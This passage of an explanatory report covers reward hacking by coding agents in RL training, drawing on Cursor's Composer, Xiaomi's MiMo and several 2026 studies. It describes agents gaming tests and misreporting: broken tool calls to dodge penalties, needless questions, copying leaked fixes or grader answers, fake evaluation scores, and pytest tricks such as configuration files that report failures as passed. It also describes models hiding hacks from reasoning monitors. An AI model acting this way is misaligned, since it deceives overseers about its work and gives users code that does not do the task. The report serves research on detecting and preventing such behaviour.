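5. The new checkpoint goes through regression tests, which check that it has not become worse at things its predecessor could do.
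6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Cursor has not published the exact reward. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with an answer, but he would not give more detail. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to judge its agents. The Keep Rate is the share of the agent's proposed code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a sign that the user is satisfied, and pasting in an error message is a sign that they are not.

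Cursor wants reactions to the current checkpoint because reactions to an older one may concern habits the model no longer has. Suppose users dislike a checkpoint that writes too few code comments, and one round of training fixes this. A second round on the same reactions would push the model to write even more comments, possibly too many. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshoot as one reason for keeping the training cycle short.

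Even fresh reactions are a noisy signal. In a simulation, developers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a real request gets only one attempt. If that attempt goes badly, the model may have made a poor choice or the task may have been very hard. Cursor needs large batches of sessions to average out this noise. A bad attempt also reaches a real person, so Cassano said real-time RL can only improve a model that is already good enough for people to use.

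Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Edits by the improved version remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. The first two measures also closely resemble the signals that Cursor describes training on, a weakness shared by OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT.

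### Broken calls that nobody scored

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that the editor carries out. Cursor originally discarded sessions from the training data if they contained invalid calls, which the editor cannot carry out. Composer then learned to send an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for doing so.

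To illustrate the incentive, suppose Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for an attempt is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

| Choice | Value if Cursor discards broken calls | Value if Cursor scores them at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Send a broken tool call | 0 | −1 |

An attempt with a chance of success p is worth 2p − 1, so under the first rule a broken call is the better choice whenever p is below 50%. Under the second rule, a broken call is never better than an attempt.

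Broken calls could spread without being rewarded. The discarded sessions had no effect on the model, but failed attempts at hard tasks made further attempts less likely. The probabilities of the model's possible actions add up to 1, so when attempts became less likely, something else had to become more likely, and broken calls carried no penalty.

The problem can be worse with a common refinement of RL, in which the training program subtracts the average reward from each score. This is harmless if every outcome has a score, but if the program ignores broken calls, each one in effect counts as an average result. The model then does better by sending a broken call whenever its chance of success is below average. Suppose the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Broken calls first replace attempts at the harder half of the tasks. The average chance among the remaining attempts is then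 75%, so broken calls become the better choice for half of those too, and so on until the model attempts almost nothing. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether Cursor subtracts an average, or how common the broken calls became.

Discarding invalid calls probably looked like ordinary data cleaning. The ROME team did something similar when it removed tasks that relied on unreliable outside services. That was safer because ROME could not choose which tasks the team removed, whereas Composer could get a session discarded by making an invalid call. Developers can safely discard data only for reasons the agent does not influence, because an agent that can trigger a discard may use it to avoid a penalty.

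Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples, which directly removes the incentive. This is about as convincing as a repair can be without measurements. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many broken calls occurred before or after the change, or explain how Cursor noticed them.

An exit that earns zero reward can be useful. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and an unwanted suggestion is a distraction. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version of the model's reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show nothing when the chance is below 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions,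 and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. The designers chose this exit and the point at which the model should take it. A programmer also loses little when the model shows nothing, whereas a broken tool call wastes time on a task that somebody wanted done.

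### Questions instead of edits

In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This was harder to repair than the first failure because asking a question is sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it had not written. In the example above, an edit with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while a question earns 0.

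Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it could not score every question at −1. A good reward would favour questions up to a point and then discourage them as they became unnecessary, but Cursor's reward never discouraged them. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that they do not describe, and write that without a repair the rate of editing falls "precipitously". In the example, the hundredth needless question scores 0, the same as the first useful one, so nothing pushes the model back towards editing.

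One possible remedy is to score the edit that follows the question and subtract a small penalty for the delay. Suppose the penalty is 0.1, and the user's answer raises the chance of success from 30% to 80% if the request was ambiguous but makes no difference if it was clear.

| Request | Edit immediately | Ask, with the question unscored | Ask, with the later edit scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy (90% chance) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
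| Clear but risky (30% chance) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ambiguous (30%, or 80% after an answer) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

If questions are not scored, Composer does best by asking about both the risky request and the ambiguous one. Once the later edit counts toward the score, asking is worthwhile only for the ambiguous request. But some users would give up before any edit, and if the training program discarded those conversations, Composer would have a new way to avoid being scored. Cursor changed its reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but Jackson and colleagues do not describe the new formula.

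### Counting what the agent does

Cursor discovered the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. This is behaviour-rate monitoring, counting how often an agent does something regardless of the reward it earns. The count is useful because a measure of quality can improve while the agent becomes less helpful.

Suppose Composer receives 100 requests, 60 of them safe and 40 risky. Users keep 90% of its edits on the safe requests and 30% on the risky ones. If it edits every time, users keep 54 + 12 = 66 edits, a Keep Rate of 66%. If it answers every risky request with a question and never goes on to make the edit, it makes 60 edits and users keep 54 of them. The Keep Rate rises to 90%, even though users receive 12 fewer useful edits and the editing rate drops from 100% to 60%. The 2.28% gain in Cursor's A/B test would therefore mean more if Cursor had also published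 the editing rate.

Developers can't tell from a count what the right rate of editing is. The rate should fall somewhat if Composer starts asking about requests that really are ambiguous, so someone has to read a sample of its questions. Counting also works only for behaviour that the developers thought to count. Edits are an obvious choice for a coding agent, but few people would have thought in advance to count ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

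Cursor also counts failed tool calls, which could reveal a return of the first failure. Heule and Katz explain that an alert goes off when expected errors, such as invalid arguments, rise well above their usual level. Cursor calculates that level separately for each tool and each model, because some models make more mistakes than others. This is sensible, but if the usual level comes from recent data, a slow increase in errors can raise it too, just as a patient spammer can shift a filter a little with each new version.

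### Tests before each release

Cursor's regression tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain explains that the instructions are deliberately short and often ambiguous, like real requests, and that Cursor replaces the tasks every few months. Cursor also tests for particular habits. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), one test presents ambiguous requests and another checks that the model does not edit code when the user only asked a question. The second test guards against too much editing, but Composer had learned to edit too little, and a model that hardly edits at all could do well on this test.

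Frequent releases make gradual decline a particular concern. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release about 33 in a week. If each sent 5% more broken calls than the last, the rate would be about five times as high by the end of the week. As with the spam filter, comparing each checkpoint with a fixed standard would expose this decline better than comparing it with the previous checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues say only that the tests check for significant regressions. They don't specify what each checkpoint is compared with or how large a drop would stop a release.

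The tests also depend on the model behaving the same way in them as in real use. Cassano said that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there. To make its tests more realistic, Cursor runs them with the same editor and server software that customers use. Jain adds that some answers look correct to an automatic grader but feel worse to a programmer, and that Cursor relies on controlled tests with live users to catch them. Some users therefore receive the worse answers before Cursor catches them.

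### Which hacks users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time RL but also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no check outside the benchmark. Real users want working code and are less forgiving, so Jackson and colleagues see each attempted hack as something like a bug report.

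A programmer will notice quickly if the code does not run or the agent has ignored the request, but neither of Cursor's own examples shows a complaint correcting the model. In the first, users may well have been annoyed by the broken calls, but Cursor had discarded those sessions, so their annoyance could not affect the reward. In the second, Cursor's engineers caught the problem by watching the editing rate. A single clarifying question usually looks reasonable, and a user who sees only a few cannot tell that the model now asks such questions far more often.

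ChatGPT's flattery is a clearer counterexample, because real users' ratings helped to cause it. Users can punish a hack only if they recognise it as bad when they give feedback. Composer's users could reward a confident summary of work that has a hidden flaw, or code that runs but has a security hole. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but many faults take longer to appear. Checking the Keep Rate again after several weeks would catch some of them, but bad code can also survive because nobody has looked at it.

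The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Jackson and colleagues write that if it truly does, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but the reward did not meet this condition in either of Cursor's own examples. Users who are unhappy enough to leave stop providing feedback, and some users never provide any. The sample may be skewed in another way too. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* mentions that the sessions Cursor could use for training came from people who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so companies that guard their code most closely are probably underrepresented.

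Developers also have more ways to catch hacks in simulations than the comparison suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that agents monitoring the training runs found hacks in simulated coding tasks. Developers can rerun a simulated task to see whether a model that asked a question could have completed the task without asking, which they can seldom find out with a real user.

### Other habits and missing figures

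Composer 2 picked up more habits during its simulated training. It began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits during training and adds rewards or penalties when it finds one. It also penalises the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not give the frequency of these habits or measure how well the added rewards worked.

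Excluding attempts that exceed the maximum length from training may create a similar problem. Some developers do this because an unfinished attempt may be poor evidence of the quality of the work. The same report cites Du and colleagues, who found that the exclusion made a model's outputs grow too quickly. The cause could be the same as with the broken calls, since an attempt that runs too long can no longer earn a bad score. Cursor saw no benefit from the exclusion in small trials and kept the long attempts in its data.

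For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a more precise way to discourage bad tool calls. If one call in several hundred fails, the final reward for the whole attempt hardly changes, so training does little to correct it. Cursor now inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to make similar predictions there without the hint. This could correct accidental mistakes, but Cursor has not published error rates with and without it.

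The largest gap in the record concerns the people who used the faulty versions. Jackson and colleagues do not report how often Composer sent broken calls that looked deliberate or asked needless questions, how long either behavior lasted, how many checkpoints had it, or how many users it affected. At one release every five hours, a behavior that lasted two days would have been in about ten versions. They also do not discuss users who might give false feedback on purpose, as spammers did to Gmail.

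Cursor's explanation of the two habits is plausible, and the arithmetic supports it, but Cursor does not describe an experiment that isolates the cause. It could have trained two copies of the same checkpoint on the same sessions, discarding the broken calls for one and penalising them for the other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help answer such questions. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 does not mention real-time RL or report whether the two repairs held. Neither does its *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a model that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data.

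## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Cursor learned from its users' reactions, but most RL for coding agents relies on automatic tests, which can grade thousands of attempts cheaply. An agent can also pass these tests by copying somebody else's fix, disabling the tests or writing the expected answers into its program. In October 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published a detailed account of this problem and the four countermeasures it took. Several experiments from the same year examine when such shortcuts spread, and an accident at Google shows how penalizing them can backfire.

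### How a wrong program passes

Many training tasks are bugs that somebody has already fixed. Developers take the project as it was just before the fix, describe the bug and ask the agent to repair it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains how the company checks the tests for such tasks. Some must fail on the broken program and pass once the original fix is in place. Others cover the rest of the program and must pass before and after the fix. Xiaomi repeats these checks eight times, because a test that sometimes fails at random would reward or punish an agent by chance.

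Even good tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) includes a program that was supposed to count the ways of colouring a grid of any size with three colours. The program instead returned a fixed answer for each of three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. This is called special-casing, and it passes the tests when the agent can see the examples they use. Tests on other grid sizes would expose this program.

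An agent can also interfere with the tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three ways to fool pytest, a common testing program for Python:

- The submitted code shuts pytest down with a signal that means success, before pytest has recorded any failures.
- The code returns an object that claims to equal everything, so a comparison with the correct answer succeeds.
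- The agent adds a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

All three tricks are possible because pytest runs the agent's code and loads its files. Hu and colleagues therefore graded each submission a second time without pytest, calling the function directly and comparing its output with the expected answer as text. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed this stricter check. The Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test results were cruder, since no tests had run.

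### Looking up the fix

If a bug already has a published fix, an agent may be able to find that fix. Xiaomi calls this solution leakage and saw it repeatedly while training MiMo, its family of language models. Xiaomi's report gives five examples from well-known Python projects.

| Project and task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| pytest: repair imports that fail on Windows | Installed version 5.4.3 and read its code |
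| Astropy: correct a misleading error message | Downloaded the file from the project's GitHub page |
| Matplotlib: keep hidden labels hidden when a plot is cleared | Copied the latest version of the project and read the relevant file |
| Django: make a form field respect its required parts | Read the change history of the bug report |
| Sphinx: remove a wrong return type from documentation | Listed the newer versions, looking for one with the fix |

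The model was open about this in its reasoning, writing in the Sphinx task that the issue was "likely fixed in later versions". A human programmer might well do the same, and most employers would be pleased to have the bug fixed quickly. But the training was meant to improve the model's ability to repair programs, and rewarding these attempts would instead train it to look for existing repairs, which wouldn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

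### Xiaomi's four countermeasures

Xiaomi began training MiMo against shortcuts before RL, in mid-training, a stage that follows the model's general training. It collected cases in which MiMo had taken a shortcut and had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, rewrite that step and continue properly. The finished examples contain both the mistake and the correction. Xiaomi reports that they improved the model's alignment but gives no measurement.

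Xiaomi then cleaned the environments the agent would work in. Preparing a task often involves building the project with the correct fix in place, which can leave traces of the fix in logs, caches and compiled files. The company deleted these traces and every later entry in the project's change history. It also blocked network access to published fixes and newer versions, and told the agent not to retrieve existing solutions. With the network blocked, none of the five shortcuts in the table should work.

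The third countermeasure was a separate "hack agent" that tried to cheat in the cleaned environments. Xiaomi gave it examples of known tricks, and it found many others that had not appeared in training. Engineers repeatedly fixed the weaknesses it exposed and ran it again, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This is a much better check than trusting the cleaning, but MiMo makes about 25,000 attempts in each training step and may still learn tricks that the hack agent never tried.

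For this reason, Xiaomi kept checking attempts during RL. A language model acting as a grader compared attempts at the same task, and if it confirmed that one had relied on a leaked or outside answer, Xiaomi set that attempt's reward to zero. MiMo tries each task 16 times, and training strengthens attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose 4 attempts solve the task honestly, 4 copy a fix and 8 fail. Ignoring Xiaomi's other adjustments, the scores relative to the average are:

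| Attempt | Copying undetected | Copying detected |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Copied fix | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Failure | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Detecting copied solutions and counting them as failures in training discourages copying and reinforces honest solutions. Counting a hack as a failure is also safer than discarding it. Cursor inadvertently taught Composer to send broken tool calls by discarding the attempts that contained them.

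The correction is weakest on hard tasks, however. If, for example, 4 attempts copy the fix and the other 12 fail, every reward becomes zero. No attempt is then above or below average, so training does not discourage copying. The grader will also miss some copied fixes. If it catches 90% of them, copying still gets an average reward of 0.1, which is more than honest work gets on a task that the model solves less than 10% of the time. A negative reward for copying would help in both situations, but it would also do more harm when the grader mistakes honest work for copying.

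Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training of both MiMo-V2.6 models. Xiaomi did not train a comparison model without the four countermeasures, so it is unclear how much they reduced hacking or which of them mattered. The figure also excludes hacks that the checks missed. If the percentage is of all attempts, 2% would be about 500 hacks per step.

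The evidence for the grader is somewhat better, because Xiaomi trained the smaller model on coding tasks both with and without it. The model trained without the grader increasingly wrote code that concealed errors, relaxed validation or changed settings to suit the evaluation, while the one trained with it tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request. Xiaomi bases these findings on separate audits and gives no counts. The grader also ranked honest solutions by quality, so the improvement may have come from the ranking rather than the penalty for hacks.

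### The same tasks for 13 models

MiMo's developers were testing their own model, but in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave the same tasks to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models had to process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged files. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, and the instructions did not mention monitoring.

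In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. An honest solution took about eight tool calls. The model instead found the answers in one of the grading program's folders and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the program that would check its submission and saw that the program never loaded the model. It then submitted an empty model file with plausible, made-up scores.

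The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%, because both started from the same pre-trained model. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by RL. R1-Zero's rate was 12 to 15 percentage points higher in each of the four groups of tasks.

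This is good evidence that something in R1-Zero's later training made it more likely to take shortcuts, and RL is the obvious candidate. But as Thaman acknowledges, the siblings' whole later training differed, not just the use of RL. RL also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. The two Claude models that took none on the standard tasks were also trained with RL, alongside other training for safety and helpfulness.

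Thaman then repeated the tasks in hardened environments, which restricted the agents' access to files, protected the grading code, varied intermediate results and checked each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading code and restricting file access were the most effective single changes, reducing exploits by 41.5% and 36.9%, but all four together did much better. This supports Xiaomi's decision to clean its environments. However, Thaman's models were not learning during the test, so the result does not show how a model would adapt if it trained in the hardened environments.

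Agents that rarely take shortcuts on ordinary tasks may take them more often on harder ones. Thaman made the honest solutions take more work, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, but left the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models then took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing on their own, but an increase in every model is unlikely to be chance.

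### Hacking that recedes and returns

Difficulty has a similar effect during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The researchers deliberately let the models overwrite the function that ran the tests, but did not suggest doing so.

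Training went through three phases. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, usually without success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that could not fail. From then on, successful hacking dominated. The same pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

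The models returned to hacking after the second phase, so anyone who looked only at that phase could have wrongly concluded that they had given it up. Wu and Tang suspected that the models retreated from hacking because it did not yet earn reward, and returned to it because honest solutions rarely earned reward either. They tested the second part of this explanation in two ways. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, although the weaker Llama model did. They also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, and found that hacking returned sooner with lower limits.

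They then tried to suppress the hacking with a penalty based on the model's internal activity. They collected pairs of sentences, one expressing an intention to take a shortcut and the other an intention to do the job properly, and measured the average difference in the model's activations. During training, the method reduced the reward of attempts whose activations leaned unusually far in the shortcut direction. For comparison, Wu and Tang trained another model with penalties from an outside judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku. The results for Phi-4-mini were:

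| Training | Hacking rate when the tests are writable | Hard and medium problems solved when they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Tests writable, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Tests writable, outside judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Tests writable, penalty from activations | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Tests never writable | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The penalty based on activations worked better than the judge, and it also reduced hacking substantially in Llama and two Qwen models. But keeping the tests out of the model's reach worked best, as the last row shows. Wu and Tang also make this point, and they present their setting as a stress test rather than a typical coding system. Their method would be more useful against loopholes the developers do not know about, but the experiment did not include any.

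### Predicting when hacking takes over

If hacking can return after a quiet period, its rate early in training is a poor predictor of its later rate. Deng and colleagues therefore tried to predict its onset, defined as the first training step when at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. They recorded 325 training runs of two sizes of Qwen3, with more than 19 million attempts in total. One loophole let the model supply its own tests, and the other let it special-case examples it could see.

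Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach the onset sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem also mattered. More attempts tended to make the onset earlier because they gave the model more chances to find a hack. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a particular hack, the chance that the hack appears at least once is 1.6% in 16 attempts at a problem and 6.2% in 64. Once the hack has earned a high reward, RL makes the model more likely to try it again.

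SimHack, their simulator, does not model the neural network itself. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities: that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It then simulates training by drawing attempts at random and updating the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is

new probability ∝ α × old probability + β

Here α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on the problem, and β adds a further change. Both depend on the latest attempts at every problem in the batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on the others. Deng and colleagues fitted these effects to real training runs.

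After being fitted to 10 runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, SimHack predicted the median onset for eight training plans on the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the plans was 0.85. Running each plan five times and using those results to predict further runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies a lot from run to run.

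The simulator also helped choose a better order for the problems. Deng and colleagues picked four orders that it predicted would delay hacking, then trained real models with them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Putting the easy problems first, a common practice, tended to make hacking start sooner. Deng and colleagues' suggested explanation, which fits Wu and Tang's results, is that this leaves the hard problems for the end, when there are few honest successes to compete with the hacks.

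If hacking starts later, developers get more useful training before they have to stop, but the loophole remains. SimHack also needs someone to label the hacks in the runs it learns from, so it cannot predict a hack that nobody has recognised. Deng and colleagues tested it only on two known loopholes and one pool of programming problems.

### From one agent to another

A developer might keep an agent that hacks its tests away from users but still let it work alongside other agents. Hu and colleagues found that the hack can then spread to those agents. They trained small open models on documents about pytest's weaknesses, then used RL with the ordinary tests until the models regularly exploited those weaknesses. They then gave 14 other models samples of this code as references for new tasks.

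The table gives the results for some of these models after they saw ten samples from a Qwen model that mostly added a configuration file. In a separate experiment, a model whose first program failed could see the error messages and try again. The last column covers only those cases.

| Model | Hacked on the first attempt | Hacked after an initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
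| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Several models copied a trick from a much weaker model, perhaps because the trick's configuration file looked like a normal part of a testing setup. Models less often copied a Gemma model's code, which shut pytest down. GPT-5.5 seemed to almost never copy such tricks until it had failed and could see why, so testing only first attempts would have missed the problem.

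The hacking could also spread through written plans. When the Qwen model planned the work and another model wrote the code, every model tested produced some hacks. With an untrained planner, they produced almost none. In another experiment, coordinating models assigned each task to one of four agents, one of which hacked the tests. Several coordinators favoured that agent because its code had a good record of passing tests.

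Hacks can persist even after the original agent has left. Hu and colleagues had agents pass their successful programs along a chain, each using the previous agent's programs as references. Suppose each agent sees k programs, of which a small share x are hacks. The chance that one of them is a hack is about kx. If an agent that sees one hack copies it with probability θ, the share of its attempts that are hacks is about kxθ. Only programs that pass go on to the next agent, so this has to be divided by u, the share of attempts that pass when there are no hacks to copy. The share of hacks is therefore multiplied at each link by

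R = kθ / u

If R is above 1, hacks that start as a small share of solutions become more common. With five references, a 10% chance of copying and a 40% success rate, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25. On easier tasks with an 80% success rate, R falls to 0.625 and the hacks die out because honest solutions displace them. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, the hacks did become more common, and the comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive.

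Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of code review. Asking agents to check whether their own program really solved the problem reduced hacking in every model, but most models still produced some hacks. A separate reviewing agent worked better. Several reviewers let through few or no hacks, though they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers were easier to fool when they knew the program had passed its tests, so developers should probably withhold that result until the review is finished.

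The models that copied the tricks had not been retrained, so they would presumably stop once the samples were gone. The source agents had also been set up to learn these particular tricks. The experiments therefore show that hacks can spread among cooperating agents, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Asking for the hack during training

In one version of their experiment, Hu and colleagues used a training prompt that described the three tricks and told the models not to use them. This delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it, and the models often hid or disguised it in their reasoning. One model still recognised the tricks as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking.

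In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour. If many of the example programs in a training set work only on the visible tests, a model trained on them will normally learn to special-case, or write code that works only on those tests, whenever it writes a program. But if the prompt asks for such code, the same examples show the model following an instruction. Training then has less effect on what the model does without that instruction, so the model special-cases less once the instruction is removed.

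Wichers and colleagues tested this in four settings, including special-casing and sycophancy. In each, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and still learned most of the useful skill. The instructions that worked best were usually those that most strongly produced the behaviour before training, so developers can choose between instructions without training a model with each one.

In a related experiment, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect can be selective. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English but still used capitals. Because the prompt had already asked for Spanish, the model learned only the capitals as a general habit.

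These experiments used fixed example answers. Inoculation is harder in RL because the model generates its own attempts, and an instruction to hack could help it discover more hacks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave a model a milder instruction during RL, that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in over 99% of cases. Without the instruction, learning to hack also made the model more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work in unrelated tests. The instruction reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90%.

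Inoculation also offers little protection against hacks developers have not thought of, because they have to know which behaviour to ask for. A model trained to cheat on request may be more willing to cheat when a user asks. Inoculation is therefore more useful as a backup to cleaned environments and graders, for the hacks they miss, than as a replacement for them.

### Google's accidental penalty

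Another safeguard is to monitor the model's written reasoning, since models often say there that they are taking a shortcut. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could detect hacks by the stronger model o3-mini by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than looking only at its actions and answers. The monitor can also be used in training, by lowering the reward whenever it finds a hack. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with more of it they learned to hide their intentions while continuing to hack.

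Google has since reported a similar result from an accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

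For example, suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, reasoning that mentions a shortcut is penalized 0.6 points, and an honest attempt has a 30% chance of passing.

| Attempt | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

The penalty makes taking a shortcut openly much less attractive, but the model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the explanation and still get the full point for passing. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because some attempts will happen to explain less than others and score higher. A larger penalty would make open shortcuts worse than honest work, but an unexplained shortcut would still be the best choice.

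The fall in hacking terms could easily have been mistaken for success. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, in line with the suspicious features. The model would have left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the later 126. Silent hacks would have become about four times as common, even though a search of the model's reasoning would have found far fewer suspicious words.

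Google also did a comparison run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The quoted passage does not give the number of hacks in the comparison run, so the 26% increase could have come from ordinary RL rather than the penalty.

Google concluded that it should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find hacks, then close the loophole or correct the tests. A penalty based on the code and commands is safer, because the model cannot avoid it just by writing less about what it did. But reasoning is an incomplete record even when it is not penalised. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning did not explicitly explain 28% of their exploits. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, where models were not penalised for disclosing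 their hacks, the Llama and Gemma models hid or disguised nearly all of them in their reasoning.
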